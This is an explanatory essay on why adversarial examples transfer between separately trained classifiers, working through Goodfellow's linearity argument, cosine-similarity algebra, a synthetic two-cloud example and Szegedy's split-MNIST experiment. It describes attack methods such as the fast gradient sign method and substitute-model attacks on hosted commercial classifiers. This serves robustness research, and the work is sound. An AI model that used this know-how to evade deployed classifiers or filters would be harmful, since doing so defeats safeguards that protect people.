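# Why models trained on different data learn similar functions, and why they then share adversarial weaknesses

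## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual example is a photograph whose pixels have been changed too faintly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image-recognition program mislabel it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. The researchers altered images to fool one neural network, then gave the same images to another network trained on an entirely separate set of examples. Some of the images also fooled the second network, which was puzzling because the researchers had computed the alterations using only the first. Many more fooled it once the researchers enlarged the alterations somewhat.

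*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that because learning algorithms generalise, models trained on different samples of the same task end up with similar weights, and that models with similar weights fail on the same altered inputs. This explanation is only a few sentences long, but it contains several separate claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

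### Telling 3s from 7s

Suppose the task is to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. Researchers usually take the digits from MNIST, a public collection of small grey images, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Each pixel is a number from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), so an image is a list of 784 numbers. A classifier is a program that takes such a list and returns a label, here "3" or "7". A learning algorithm produces the classifier by working through a training set, a large number of digits with their correct labels, and adjusting the classifier's internal numbers until most of its answers are right. Any program produced this way is called a model.

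The simplest model of this sort is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel's value by its own number, called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and returns "7" if the total is above zero and "3" if it is below. The 784 weights together form the weight vector, which defines a direction in 784-dimensional space, so one can compare two weight vectors by the angle between them. The cosine of that angle, called their cosine similarity, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A deep neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, and can therefore compute rules that no single weighted sum can.

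A model could do perfectly on its training set by memorising the answers, so the important test is how well it does on new digits. A model generalises if it performs nearly as well on new inputs from the same source as on its training examples. Statisticians call that source the data distribution. Here, it is the 3s and 7s that people write, scanned in the same way. An input is off the distribution if the source would almost never produce it, such as a 3 with a very specific pattern of faint speckles across the whole image.

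Darkening a 3 slightly wherever the weight favours "7", and lightening it slightly wherever the weight favours "3", makes an adversarial example for the linear classifier. No single pixel changes much, but every change pushes the total in the same direction, so several hundred small changes together shift it a lot. Random speckle of the same strength has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s and found that the most damaging pattern of changes did not look, to a person, related to either digit.

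The attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under a chosen measure. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, and another is the overall distance between the original image and the altered one. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) later came to prefer a wider definition of the adversarial example, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it starts from a small change. The narrower sense is relevant here because the argument about similar weights concerns small changes.

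Suppose two people each collect their own 3s and 7s and each train a classifier. An attacker alters a 3 until the first classifier, the source model, returns "7", and then gives the altered digit to the second classifier, the target model. If the target also returns "7", the adversarial example has transferred. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source that also fool the target. This rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, since larger changes generally fool more models.

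### The four claims

Goodfellow and colleagues reason by way of a linear classifier. Deep networks, they hypothesise, all resemble the linear classifier that one would get from the same training data. That classifier comes out with much the same weights whichever part of the data it learns from, "simply because machine learning algorithms are able to generalize". If so, two deep networks trained on different samples resemble nearly the same linear classifier, and hence each other. Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true:

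1. Models that generalise agree with each other on typical inputs.
2. Models that agree on typical inputs have similar weights, or at least compute similar functions on other inputs too.
3. Models with similar weights give way to changes in the same directions.
4. Deep networks behave enough like linear classifiers for this to apply to them.

If two classifiers each get nearly every new digit right, they can give different answers only on the few digits that at least one of them gets wrong. Their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they differ, must therefore be small on typical inputs.

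The weakest step in the argument is the one from agreement to similar weights, and the phrase "simply because" glosses over the difficulty. Generalisation concerns a model's answers on the data distribution, but adversarial examples lie outside it. For example, almost nobody writing a 3 or a 7 leaves ink in the extreme corners of the image, so a classifier can have any weights on those pixels without changing its answers on ordinary digits. Two classifiers could therefore agree on everything people write and still have completely different weights on the corner pixels. An attacker can exploit either classifier's weights there by putting ink in the corners.

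Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already raised a version of this worry in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), which independently arrived at a similar method of attack. They pointed out that training constrains a classifier little where data are scarce, so an attacker whose input ends up there cannot be confident of success. They proposed steering the altered input towards regions with many legitimate examples, where the attacker's estimate of the classifier is more reliable.

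The two classifiers may still end up with similar weights, but something besides accuracy would have to cause the similarity. The obvious candidate is regularisation, which is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Weight decay, the standard example, penalises large weights, so it would shrink the useless corner weights towards zero in both classifiers and make those weights similar. The similarity would then come from both the data and the training method, and generalisation would be only part of the reason.

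For deep networks, the claim also has to be about functions rather than weights. Reordering the units inside a network, along with their connections, gives a different list of weights that computes exactly the same answers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows that if two networks compute the same function, every attack on the raw input carries over, however different their internal representations are. Attacks on the internal representations typically do not. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, also cite work that found no similarity between the weights of different models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That finding would defeat the argument if it depended on weights alone. Goodfellow and colleagues use the safer wording "similar functions" in their closing summary.

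The claim about directions is better supported, and part of it can be proved. A linear classifier's weights determine which change is most damaging, so two classifiers with nearly equal weights are most damaged by nearly the same change. The claim also explains why an attacker doesn't need to be precise, because any digit moved far enough in roughly the right direction will be misclassified. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, and a direction that works on one classifier has a fair chance of working on a similar one.

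Goodfellow and colleagues thought these broad regions were enough on their own to explain why one image fools many models. They used the similarity of the models' weights to explain why the fooled models often give the *same* wrong answer. Two models that misclassify an image can give different wrong answers when there are ten digits to choose from, but not when there are only 3s and 7s.

The remaining claim is that deep networks are linear enough for the argument to apply. This is plausible because engineers deliberately build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore damage a deep one, and they found that it did. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the network's error according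 to a linear approximation. They also found that when an adversarial image fooled both a deep network and a linear classifier, the two usually picked the same wrong digit. A much less linear model, which responds strongly only near particular points, matched the deep network's mistakes less often.

This is decent evidence of a resemblance, though Goodfellow and colleagues concede that it does not explain every mistake models share. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also reports the objection that a network may be close to linear for small changes but not for large ones.

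### The rival account

In 2014, researchers attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples along with the general pattern. On this view, a deep network has so many adjustable numbers that the function it learns changes sharply and erratically between training examples, and an adversarial example is a spot where one of these changes happens to lie close to an ordinary image. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, compatibly, that adversarial images might occupy tiny "pockets" that are too improbable to turn up in a test set yet close to almost every image in it, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number.

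If overfitting caused adversarial examples, two networks trained on different digits would fit different accidents in their data, and there would be no reason for their adversarial examples to coincide. Levine argues in *Adversarial Examples*, a Berkeley lecture, that the overfitting account predicts that different models would have very different adversarial examples, that simple models such as linear classifiers would be largely free of them, and that the boundary between classes would be highly irregular nearby. Levine thinks the evidence contradicts all three predictions, and is firmest about the first. Szegedy and colleagues had already concluded that overfitting could not fully explain adversarial examples, because different models share them. Goodfellow went further in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for general readers, and listed extreme nonlinearity among the myths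 about the subject.

So shared errors are strong evidence against the overfitting account but much weaker evidence for the linear one, because other kinds of similarity would produce them too. Two models might rely on the same features of the data without being linear, or their decision boundaries might run close together for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues list several such explanations and treat the cause of adversarial examples as an open question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also says researchers are still trying to understand why attacks transfer.

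### What sharing means in practice

The first consequence is that keeping a model secret protects it less than one would expect. An attacker who knows nothing of a spam filter's weights can train a substitute on similar emails, find changes that fool the substitute, and send the altered emails to the real filter. Biggio and colleagues had already considered such an attacker, who has neither the target model nor its training data but can draw a separate sample from the same source. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained their substitute on the target's outputs for their own queries and used it against commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, both of which misclassified most of the altered inputs. Querying the target lets an attacker try to make the substitute match it more closely, while an attacker who has only their own data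 depends partly on luck, as Goodfellow noted in the 2018 lecture.

The other consequence is that a second model installed to catch the errors of the first may make the same errors, although people usually assume that the two will fail at different times. Software engineers learned long ago to distrust that assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

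Language models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, according to findings cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). These are ordinary errors that no attacker caused, but they hurt people in the same way. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that someone misjudged by one system gains little by trying another with the same blind spot, so the harm can fall repeatedly on the same people.

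Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker may need only a few different attacks to break most of the models in use, even where the models look varied. They attribute this to developers using overlapping data and similar training methods, and often training one model on the outputs of another (distillation).

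### Where each claim meets a test

The simplest test uses two linear classifiers trained on different samples of 3s and 7s. Because it involves no deep networks, it isolates the steps from agreement to similar weights and from similar weights to shared weaknesses. A second test trains deep networks on separate halves of a dataset to see whether the same pattern holds when they share no training examples.

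One possible reason that models agree even on atypical inputs is that the data contain non-robust features and that accurate models pick up the same ones. These features are patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Experiments with images that look mislabelled bear on this explanation. Accurate models could also have quite different weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) states the hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer between any two models that are accurate and not robust, then constructs a task on which it fails by adding an extra cue to images of digits.

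Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against itself, and weight decay both test how far the similarity depends on the training method. Ensembles, groups of models that decide jointly, test whether designers can keep the agreement on typical inputs while removing the shared weaknesses. Language models from different developers are the hardest case for the claim about linearity. An attacker who edits text has to add, remove or replace whole pieces of it and cannot change each one slightly, so if attacks still transfer between these models, linearity alone cannot fully explain why.

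## Two linear classifiers trained on different samples

For linear classifiers, the argument does not need its claim about deep networks, and much of the rest can be settled with ordinary algebra. Suppose two people each train a linear classifier on their own 3s and 7s. It is easy to prove that the classifiers agree on most digits if both are accurate, and that the same changes to an image fool both if their weights are similar. Whether agreement on digits leads to similar weights depends on a property of the data, which algebra can identify.

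Let x be the list of pixel values, w the weight vector, and w·x the weighted sum of the pixels. The classifier's score is w·x plus a constant. Let the label y be +1 for a 7 and −1 for a 3. Then y times the score is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

### How often the two can disagree

Two classifiers can disagree only on digits that at least one of them gets wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If each has an error rate of 1.6%, they can disagree on at most 3.2% of new digits. This limit holds for any two models, linear or not, regardless of how much their training sets overlap.

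For two models with the same error rate e, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2e. In practice it is often close to e. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes experiments in which Nakkiran and Bansal compared pairs of neural networks, decision trees and other models, and found disagreement rates almost equal to e. When there are only two labels, this means that the two models share about half their mistakes, even without an attacker. At an error rate of 1.6%, both models would be wrong on about 0.8% of inputs, compared with about 0.03% if their mistakes were independent.

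*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average over training runs, under a condition called calibration. A group of models trained with different random seeds is well calibrated if the labels chosen by 80% of the models are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other share. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when one would want to rely on the equality. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, and the purpose of estimating error from disagreement was to avoid needing them. The ceiling of 2e on disagreement holds whether or not the models are calibrated.

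Counting wrong answers ignores how far each score lies from zero. A finer result holds for squared error, which takes the gap between the score and the label (+1 or −1) and squares it. Fix one input and imagine training a model on a fresh random sample over and over. The score for that input will vary from sample to sample around some mean m, with some variance V. Now let f₁ and f₂ be the scores from two independent samples of the same size. Their difference is (f₁ − m) − (f₂ − m), and squaring it gives

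(f₁ − m)² + (f₂ − m)² − 2(f₁ − m)(f₂ − m).

The first two terms each average V, the variance, and the last averages zero because the samples are independent. The mean squared difference between the two scores is therefore 2V.

A model's excess risk is its expected squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. It is the sum of the variance and the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the mean score m and the best possible score. Neither term can be negative, so the variance is at most the excess risk, and the mean squared difference between the two models is at most twice the excess risk. So if a training method generalises almost optimally, two models it trains on independent samples must give almost the same scores on typical inputs.

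Researchers also use the identity in reverse. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) split a training set into separate parts, estimated the variance from how much the resulting models differed, and subtracted it from the total error to get the bias. The drawback is that using more parts leaves fewer examples in each.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) tested this on real images in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The simplest denoiser is linear, meaning it multiplies a noisy image by a table of weights to get a cleaner one. Wang and colleagues trained linear denoisers on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. The squared difference between two denoisers matched the variance their theory predicted, including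 the factor of two, and for large samples it shrank in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training images. The difference shrinks because a linear denoiser depends on its training images only through the average image and the way pixel values vary together (their covariance), and both are nearly the same in two large samples from the same source.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of inequality to attacked inputs instead of typical ones. Suppose the first classifier gets 99% of the attacked digits wrong. The second classifier's error rate on those digits is then at least 99% minus the rate at which the two disagree on them, so the second can do well only if it often disagrees with the first there. Accuracy on ordinary digits doesn't limit that disagreement, so we have to look at the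 weights.

### How an attack on one classifier shifts the other

The attacker adds δ, another list of 784 numbers, to the image x. This changes the score by w·δ, which does not depend on x, so a pattern that lowers the score of one 7 lowers the score of every 7 by the same amount.

Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Doing the reverse lowers the score by the same amount. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 784 × ε × m if the average absolute weight is m. If the weights are of roughly equal size, random speckle of the same strength typically shifts the score by only √784 × ε × m = 28 × ε × m, about 1/28 as much. The gap widens with more pixels because the deliberate shift grows in proportion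 to the number of pixels, while the random shift grows only with its square root.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on images of 3s and 7s. They used logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, in which the score determines a probability for each label. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from no ink to full ink. People can still read the altered digits because nearly every pixel in the originals is close to pure black or pure white. For a linear classifier, this method finds the most damaging change possible for a given ε.

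Suppose a second classifier, with weights w₂, receives the altered digit. The change to each pixel pushes the second score the same way as the first if the pixel's two weights have the same sign, and the opposite way if they differ. The net shift is ε times the difference between the second classifier's total absolute weight on the matching pixels and its total on the others. If the matching pixels carry 90% of the second classifier's total absolute weight, the attack achieves 80% of the shift that an attack designed for that classifier would. The attacker can therefore get the sign wrong on quite a few pixels, especially those with small weights, and still produce most of the shift.

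The result is tidier if the budget limits the overall length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Call this length η. The worst change for the first classifier is a step of length η along w₁, in the direction that moves the score away from the correct label:

δ = −y η w₁ / ‖w₁‖,

where ‖w₁‖ is the length of w₁. The second classifier's score then changes by w₂·δ = −y η (w₂·w₁) / ‖w₁‖. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and their cosine similarity, so the score moves towards the wrong label by

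η ‖w₂‖ cos(w₁, w₂).

Hsu and colleagues prove this as a theorem about the loss of any linear model on inputs that an attacker altered to fool the best-fitting linear model. A step of length η aimed at the second classifier would move its score by η‖w₂‖. The cosine between the two weight vectors is the fraction of that movement produced by a step of the same length aimed at the first classifier. When the cosine is 1, the attack on the first classifier works as well on the second as one designed for it. When it is 0, the attack leaves the second classifier's score unchanged, and when it is negative, the attack moves that score further towards the right answer.

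This also explains why enlarging the change makes it transfer more often, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with deep networks. A digit at distance r from the second classifier's boundary crosses it once η times the cosine exceeds r. The change must therefore be only 25% larger than in a direct attack if the cosine is 0.8, but five times as large if the cosine is 0.2. Even 0.2 is much larger than chance would typically produce, since two random directions in 784 dimensions usually have a cosine of only about 1/28, or 0.04, positive or negative.

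Hsu and colleagues also show that for the exponential loss, a common loss function, the attack multiplies a unit-length model's loss by a factor that depends only on η and the cosine, so models more similar to the attacked one always suffer a larger proportional increase. They are interested in defence by switching to a different but equally good model after an attack, and the theorem means that the replacement's w has to point in a different direction. They note that changing only the constant in the score gives no protection of this kind, because it moves the boundary without turning it.

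Goodfellow illustrated the argument in his 2018 lecture with a picture of two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. The weights look alike, and according to the caption the classifiers "thus will have similar adversarial examples". This follows from the cosine formula if the cosine is high. But the caption gives neither a cosine nor a transfer rate, so the picture illustrates the claim without measuring it. It also doesn't explain why the weights are similar.

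### An example where every quantity is known

Replacing the digits with artificial data lets us calculate how the amount of data affects the cosine. Each input still has 784 numbers. An input with label y is yμ plus random noise, where μ is a fixed vector of length 2 and the noise added to each number is an independent standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). The inputs form two round clouds, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study the same kind of data, with clouds further apart, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

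Each person trains a classifier by averaging y·x over n examples and using the result as the weight vector. Multiplying by y flips the inputs with label −1, so every term is centred on μ and the average estimates μ. The weight vector is therefore μ plus noise with variance 1/n in each pixel. The squared length of μ is 4 and that of the noise is about 784/n, so the squared length of the weight vector is about 4 + 784/n.

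A second classifier, trained on a separate sample, has the same μ in it and different leftover noise. The two noise vectors are independent and so nearly perpendicular, and the dot product of the two weight vectors is about 4. The cosine similarity is therefore about

ρ = 4 / (4 + 784/n).

Dividing the score of a new input by the length of the weight vector, then multiplying by the label, gives a normal variable with variance 1 and mean about 2√ρ. The classifier is right when this variable is positive, which happens with probability about Φ(2√ρ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Because the two clouds overlap, even the best possible rule, which uses μ itself as its weight vector, is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%.

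By the cosine formula, an attack of length η on the first classifier lowers the second classifier's mean by ηρ. With η = 4, the attack raises the second classifier's error rate to Φ(4ρ − 2√ρ). The cosine between a trained weight vector and μ is about √ρ, so the same attack raises the best possible rule's error rate to about Φ(4√ρ − 2).

| Examples per classifier | Cosine similarity | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Second classifier's error under attack | Best possible rule's error under the same attack |
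|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 82% | 27% | 46% | 42% |
| 784 | 0.80 | 96% | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 98% | 1% | 97% | 98% |

The 2014 argument holds for these data as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. As the classifiers are trained on more examples, they generalise better, their weights move closer together, and attacks transfer more often. The two weight vectors resemble each other only because both resemble μ. The rest of the first classifier's weight vector is noise, and the part of an attack along that noise hardly affects the second classifier.

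The weights converge more slowly than the accuracy does. With 50 training examples, the classifiers are right 82% of the time, but the cosine similarity between their weights is only 0.20, and an attack built on one loses about four-fifths of its effect on the other. Going from 784 examples to 10,000 adds just over one percentage point of accuracy, while the cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.98. Pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well attacks transfer between them.

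The finding that disagreement equals error does not hold at every sample size. With 784 examples the two rates are nearly equal (3.9% and 3.7%). With 50 examples the disagreement rate is well above the error rate of 18%, and with 10,000 it is well below the error rate of 2.4%. With that much data, the classifiers make nearly all the same mistakes, on inputs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary because the clouds overlap. This agreement on wrong answers is a failure of calibration.

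The attack size η = 4 equals the distance between the centres of the two clouds, μ and −μ. An attack of that length along μ therefore moves an input from its own cloud to the matching position in the other, where it is statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary member of the other class. The best possible rule then gives it the other label 97.7% of the time, and it would be odd to call that a flaw on these data. The attack transfers because both classifiers have learned a direction that does distinguish the classes.

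The change is small by the usual measures. Two ordinary inputs with the same label are typically about 40 apart, ten times the length of the attack. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 784 pixels, each moves by 1/7, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, so nobody looking at single pixels would notice. The signal consists of many faint pieces, and an attacker can reverse all of them at once with a small change. In the terms of the first section, it is a non-robust feature. The analogy with handwriting fails here, because a person looking at an altered 3 still sees a 3. The artificial data have no human reader, so only the clouds determine which label is correct.

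With a budget of 2, half the distance between the centres, the second classifier's error rates are about 31%, 43% and 49%. Attacks still transfer more when the classifiers are trained on more data, but an attack of this length moves a typical input only about as far as the boundary, so even perfectly matched classifiers get about half of the inputs right.

Schmidt and colleagues prove a stronger result about this kind of data, for learners that share a sample. In their setting, one training example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. But if an attacker can change each pixel by a small fixed amount, the number of examples needed to train a classifier that resists the attack grows with the square root of the number of pixels. This holds for every learning method, linear or not.

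The proof constructs a single change that transfers to every classifier trained on the same sample. The attacker computes the best estimate of the class centre from that sample, then subtracts it from every input labelled +1 and adds it to every input labelled −1. Given only the sample, the two altered classes have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier built from the sample can be expected to do better than chance. The attack works only if the change is within the attacker's size limit, which it is when the sample is small, because the best estimate is then closer to zero. The models fail together because they all have the same limited information, so the proof does not require them to be similar. It does not cover classifiers trained on separate samples, for which the cosine still matters.

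Classifiers can use the same information without sharing a weakness. Schmidt and colleagues also study data in which every pixel is either −1 or +1, which is closer to MNIST's black-and-white images. Linear classifiers again need many examples to resist an attack, and none can resist one that changes pixels by more than a certain amount. A slightly nonlinear classifier that first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1 avoids this weakness. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so the classifier needs only one example to learn to resist these attacks.

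### What accuracy leaves undetermined

In the two-cloud example, unlike with handwritten digits, the noise affects every pixel equally, so the inputs vary in every direction and the data provide information about every weight.

Squared error makes the difference precise. Let w* be the best possible weight vector for a linear model (leaving the constant aside), and w some other one. On an input x their scores differ by (w − w*)·x. Averaging the square of this over the data distribution gives the excess risk of w, measured against the best linear model:

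(w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*).

Here Σ is the second-moment matrix, a table of the average product of every pair of pixel values. No other term appears because the errors that w* still makes are uncorrelated with every pixel; otherwise, adjusting a weight could improve w*. The superscript T means that the vector is laid on its side so that the multiplication works.

A deviation from the best weights reduces accuracy in proportion to how much the inputs vary in the direction of the deviation. If the inputs do not vary in some direction, a deviation there has no effect on accuracy, however large. Hsu and colleagues note that the near-optimal weight vectors form an ellipsoid whose shape depends on this matrix. The ellipsoid is short in directions where the inputs vary a lot and long where they vary little. If the inputs are typically a hundredth as large along one direction as along another, the weights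 can deviate a hundred times as far along the first for the same loss of accuracy. Two classifiers that generalise well both lie inside a small ellipsoid, but their weights can still differ greatly in the directions where it is long.

In the smallest example, each input has two pixels that are always equal. If one classifier has weights (1, 0) and another has weights (0, 1), their scores are identical on every input the source could produce, even though the cosine similarity between their weight vectors is 0. An attacker who changes only the first pixel changes the first classifier's score but not the second's. If the attacker changes both pixels equally, the pixels still match and both scores change by the same amount.

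A classifier with weights (100, −99) also gives the same scores on all the data. For this one, raising the first pixel by 0.01 shifts the score by a full point, a hundred times as much as it shifts the first classifier. No test on ordinary data could tell these three classifiers apart, because the difference shows only on inputs where the two pixels differ. (Weight decay would settle on equal weights of ½ each in every case, and so create a similarity that the data do not require.)

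Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, did the same thing with real 3s and 7s. They trained a logistic regression and looked for the direction in which the training digits vary least. On MNIST, such a direction lies mostly in the blank outer pixels. They made five classifiers by adding k times this direction to the weights, with values of k from 0 to 100. All five misclassified 2.0% of the test digits. As k grew, smaller and smaller changes along the added direction were enough to turn a confident "3" into a confident "7".

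One can push their construction a little further. Take a classifier w that gives no weight to some unused direction u of length 1, and make two copies with weights w + ku and w − ku. On every real digit both return exactly the same score as the original. Their cosine similarity is

(‖w‖² − k²) / (‖w‖² + k²),

which turns negative as soon as k exceeds the length of w and approaches −1 as k grows. These two classifiers have a disagreement rate of zero and nearly opposite weights. An attack that fools one of them makes the other *more* confident of the right answer. This is as complete a counterexample as one could ask for to the step from agreement to similar weights, and it uses the very digits on which Goodfellow and colleagues made their case.

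The trick also works without MNIST's blank margins. Tanay and colleagues altered a small neural network that reads photographed house numbers, in which no pixel stays constant across images. They made its first layer respond strongly to 32 directions along which the images vary little. The network's accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median length of the change needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

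An earlier paper on linear classifiers, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), measures the effect by comparing each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer average. The paper shows that the strength of the adversarial examples depends only on the angle between the two classifiers. That angle can grow without any loss of accuracy. In the two-cloud example, averaging y·x directly estimates the nearest-centroid classifier, which is another reason the weights behave so well there.

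All these classifiers were built deliberately, and ordinary training usually would not produce anything like them in directions where the data are always zero. Each gradient step adds some multiple of the training images to the weights, so a pixel that is blank in every image keeps its starting weight. Two classifiers that start from zero will therefore have matching weights on that pixel, but only because they started the same way, and two with different random starting weights would keep the difference.

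Weights are harder to estimate along directions in which the data vary little. Suppose we fit a linear model by least squares to n training examples whose labels contain random noise. The error in the weight along a given direction then has a variance of roughly the variance of the label noise divided by the product of n and the variance of the inputs in that direction. With a label noise variance of 1 and 1,000 examples, the typical error is about 0.03 along a direction where the inputs have variance 1, and about 3.2 where they have variance 0.0001.

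On ordinary inputs, each of the two errors changes a typical score by about 0.03, because the larger error is in the second direction, where the inputs are a hundred times smaller. But an attacker can make an input large in that direction. A step of length 1 along it shifts the score by about 3.2, more than enough to flip a label when the scores are meant to be +1 or −1. The second person's model will have an error of similar size in the same direction, but the sign of that error is independent of the first, so the attack is as likely to help that model as to hurt it.

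Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in linear diffusion models when they chained the noise-removing steps together to produce a finished image. As the training sets of faces grew, the differences between two such models shrank first in the directions where faces vary most. The differences in directions of low variation, which hold the fine detail, did not shrink until the sets were much larger.

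*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) covers the most extreme case, linear models with so many weights that they can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Under certain conditions on the data, these models still predict new inputs almost as well as the best possible model. The paper proves that they can nonetheless be extremely vulnerable to small deliberate changes to their inputs, and that this vulnerability comes from fitting the noise. Two people's samples contain unrelated noise, so there is no reason for their models to share this part of the vulnerability. The old overfitting account is therefore right that much of these models' weakness comes from fitting noise, and it correctly implies that attacks exploiting that part will not reliably transfer.

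The same reasoning supports the advice of Biggio and colleagues to steer an altered input towards regions with many legitimate examples. A change along directions in which the data vary a lot exploits weights that any accurate linear classifier must get roughly right, so it should also work on someone else's classifier. A much smaller change may fool the source model if it follows directions in which the data vary little, but whether it transfers depends on how the other classifier was trained.

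## Networks trained on separate halves of a dataset

A year before Goodfellow and colleagues offered their explanation, Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two separate halves and trained three deep networks to tell all ten digits apart. Networks A and B learned from one half and network C from the other. A and C each have two inner layers of 100 units, while B's two inner layers have 123 and 456 units. All three generalise about equally well, misclassifying 2.0% to 2.1% of the test digits and 2.3% to 2.5% of the digits in the half not used to train them.

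For each network and each test digit, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. The search trades the size of the change against the network's error, and keeps adjusting the trade until the change only just succeeds. They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which came to about 0.06 on the scale from no ink (0) to full ink (1). They then gave the altered digits to the other two networks. In a second round they stretched every change to 0.1 while keeping its direction. (The paper calls this a 40% increase, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is nearer two-thirds.)

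| Digits altered to fool | Wrong answers from A (first half) | Wrong answers from B (first half) | Wrong answers from C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, smallest change | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B, smallest change | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C, smallest change | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
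| C, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Random noise barely raises the error above its usual 2%, so even the 5% to 8% error rates in the upper rows reflect some shared weakness between networks with no training digits in common. At a distortion of 0.1, the sharing across halves is clear, with error rates of 22% to 50%. But A and B, which learned from the same digits, fool each other almost every time at that level.

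All three networks generalise equally well, so generalisation cannot explain why A and B share more weaknesses with each other than either does with C. The obvious explanation is that A and B were trained on the same data. Similar layouts cannot explain it, because A and B have different layouts, and C's stretched attacks fooled B more often than they fooled A, which has the same layout as C. The two-cloud example in the previous section suggests how shared data could have this effect. Each weight vector there was the true direction μ plus noise from its training sample, so two classifiers trained on the same sample share the noise as well as μ, while two trained on separate samples share only μ. If something similar happens in deep networks, the gap between 22–50% and 96–98% comes from chance features of a particular set of 30,000 digits, and it should narrow as the training sets grow.

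The overfitting account is therefore partly right. Szegedy and colleagues left room for this when they concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to a particular model or training set. In the 2014 argument, generalisation is the only explanation for the similarity of the weights, but on these figures it accounts for well under half of what A and B share.

The experiment was small, though, with one split, one network trained on the second half, and no repetition with new starting weights, so the difference between 27% and 50% may be due to chance. The benefit of shared data is also hard to see at the smallest changes, where A's attacks fooled B 26.2% of the time but B's fooled A only 6.25% of the time, no more often than attacks from the network trained on the other half. Shared data also doesn't always matter more than shared design. *What Makes Adversarial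 Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on programs that detect faked images. One transferred mainly between detectors built on the same underlying network, and the other mainly between detectors with the same pretraining and training data.

### Why the size of the change matters so much

By the cosine formula, the smallest step that crosses one linear boundary falls short of another at the same distance unless the two weight vectors point in exactly the same direction. Two models can therefore be quite similar even if the smallest adversarial changes rarely transfer between them.

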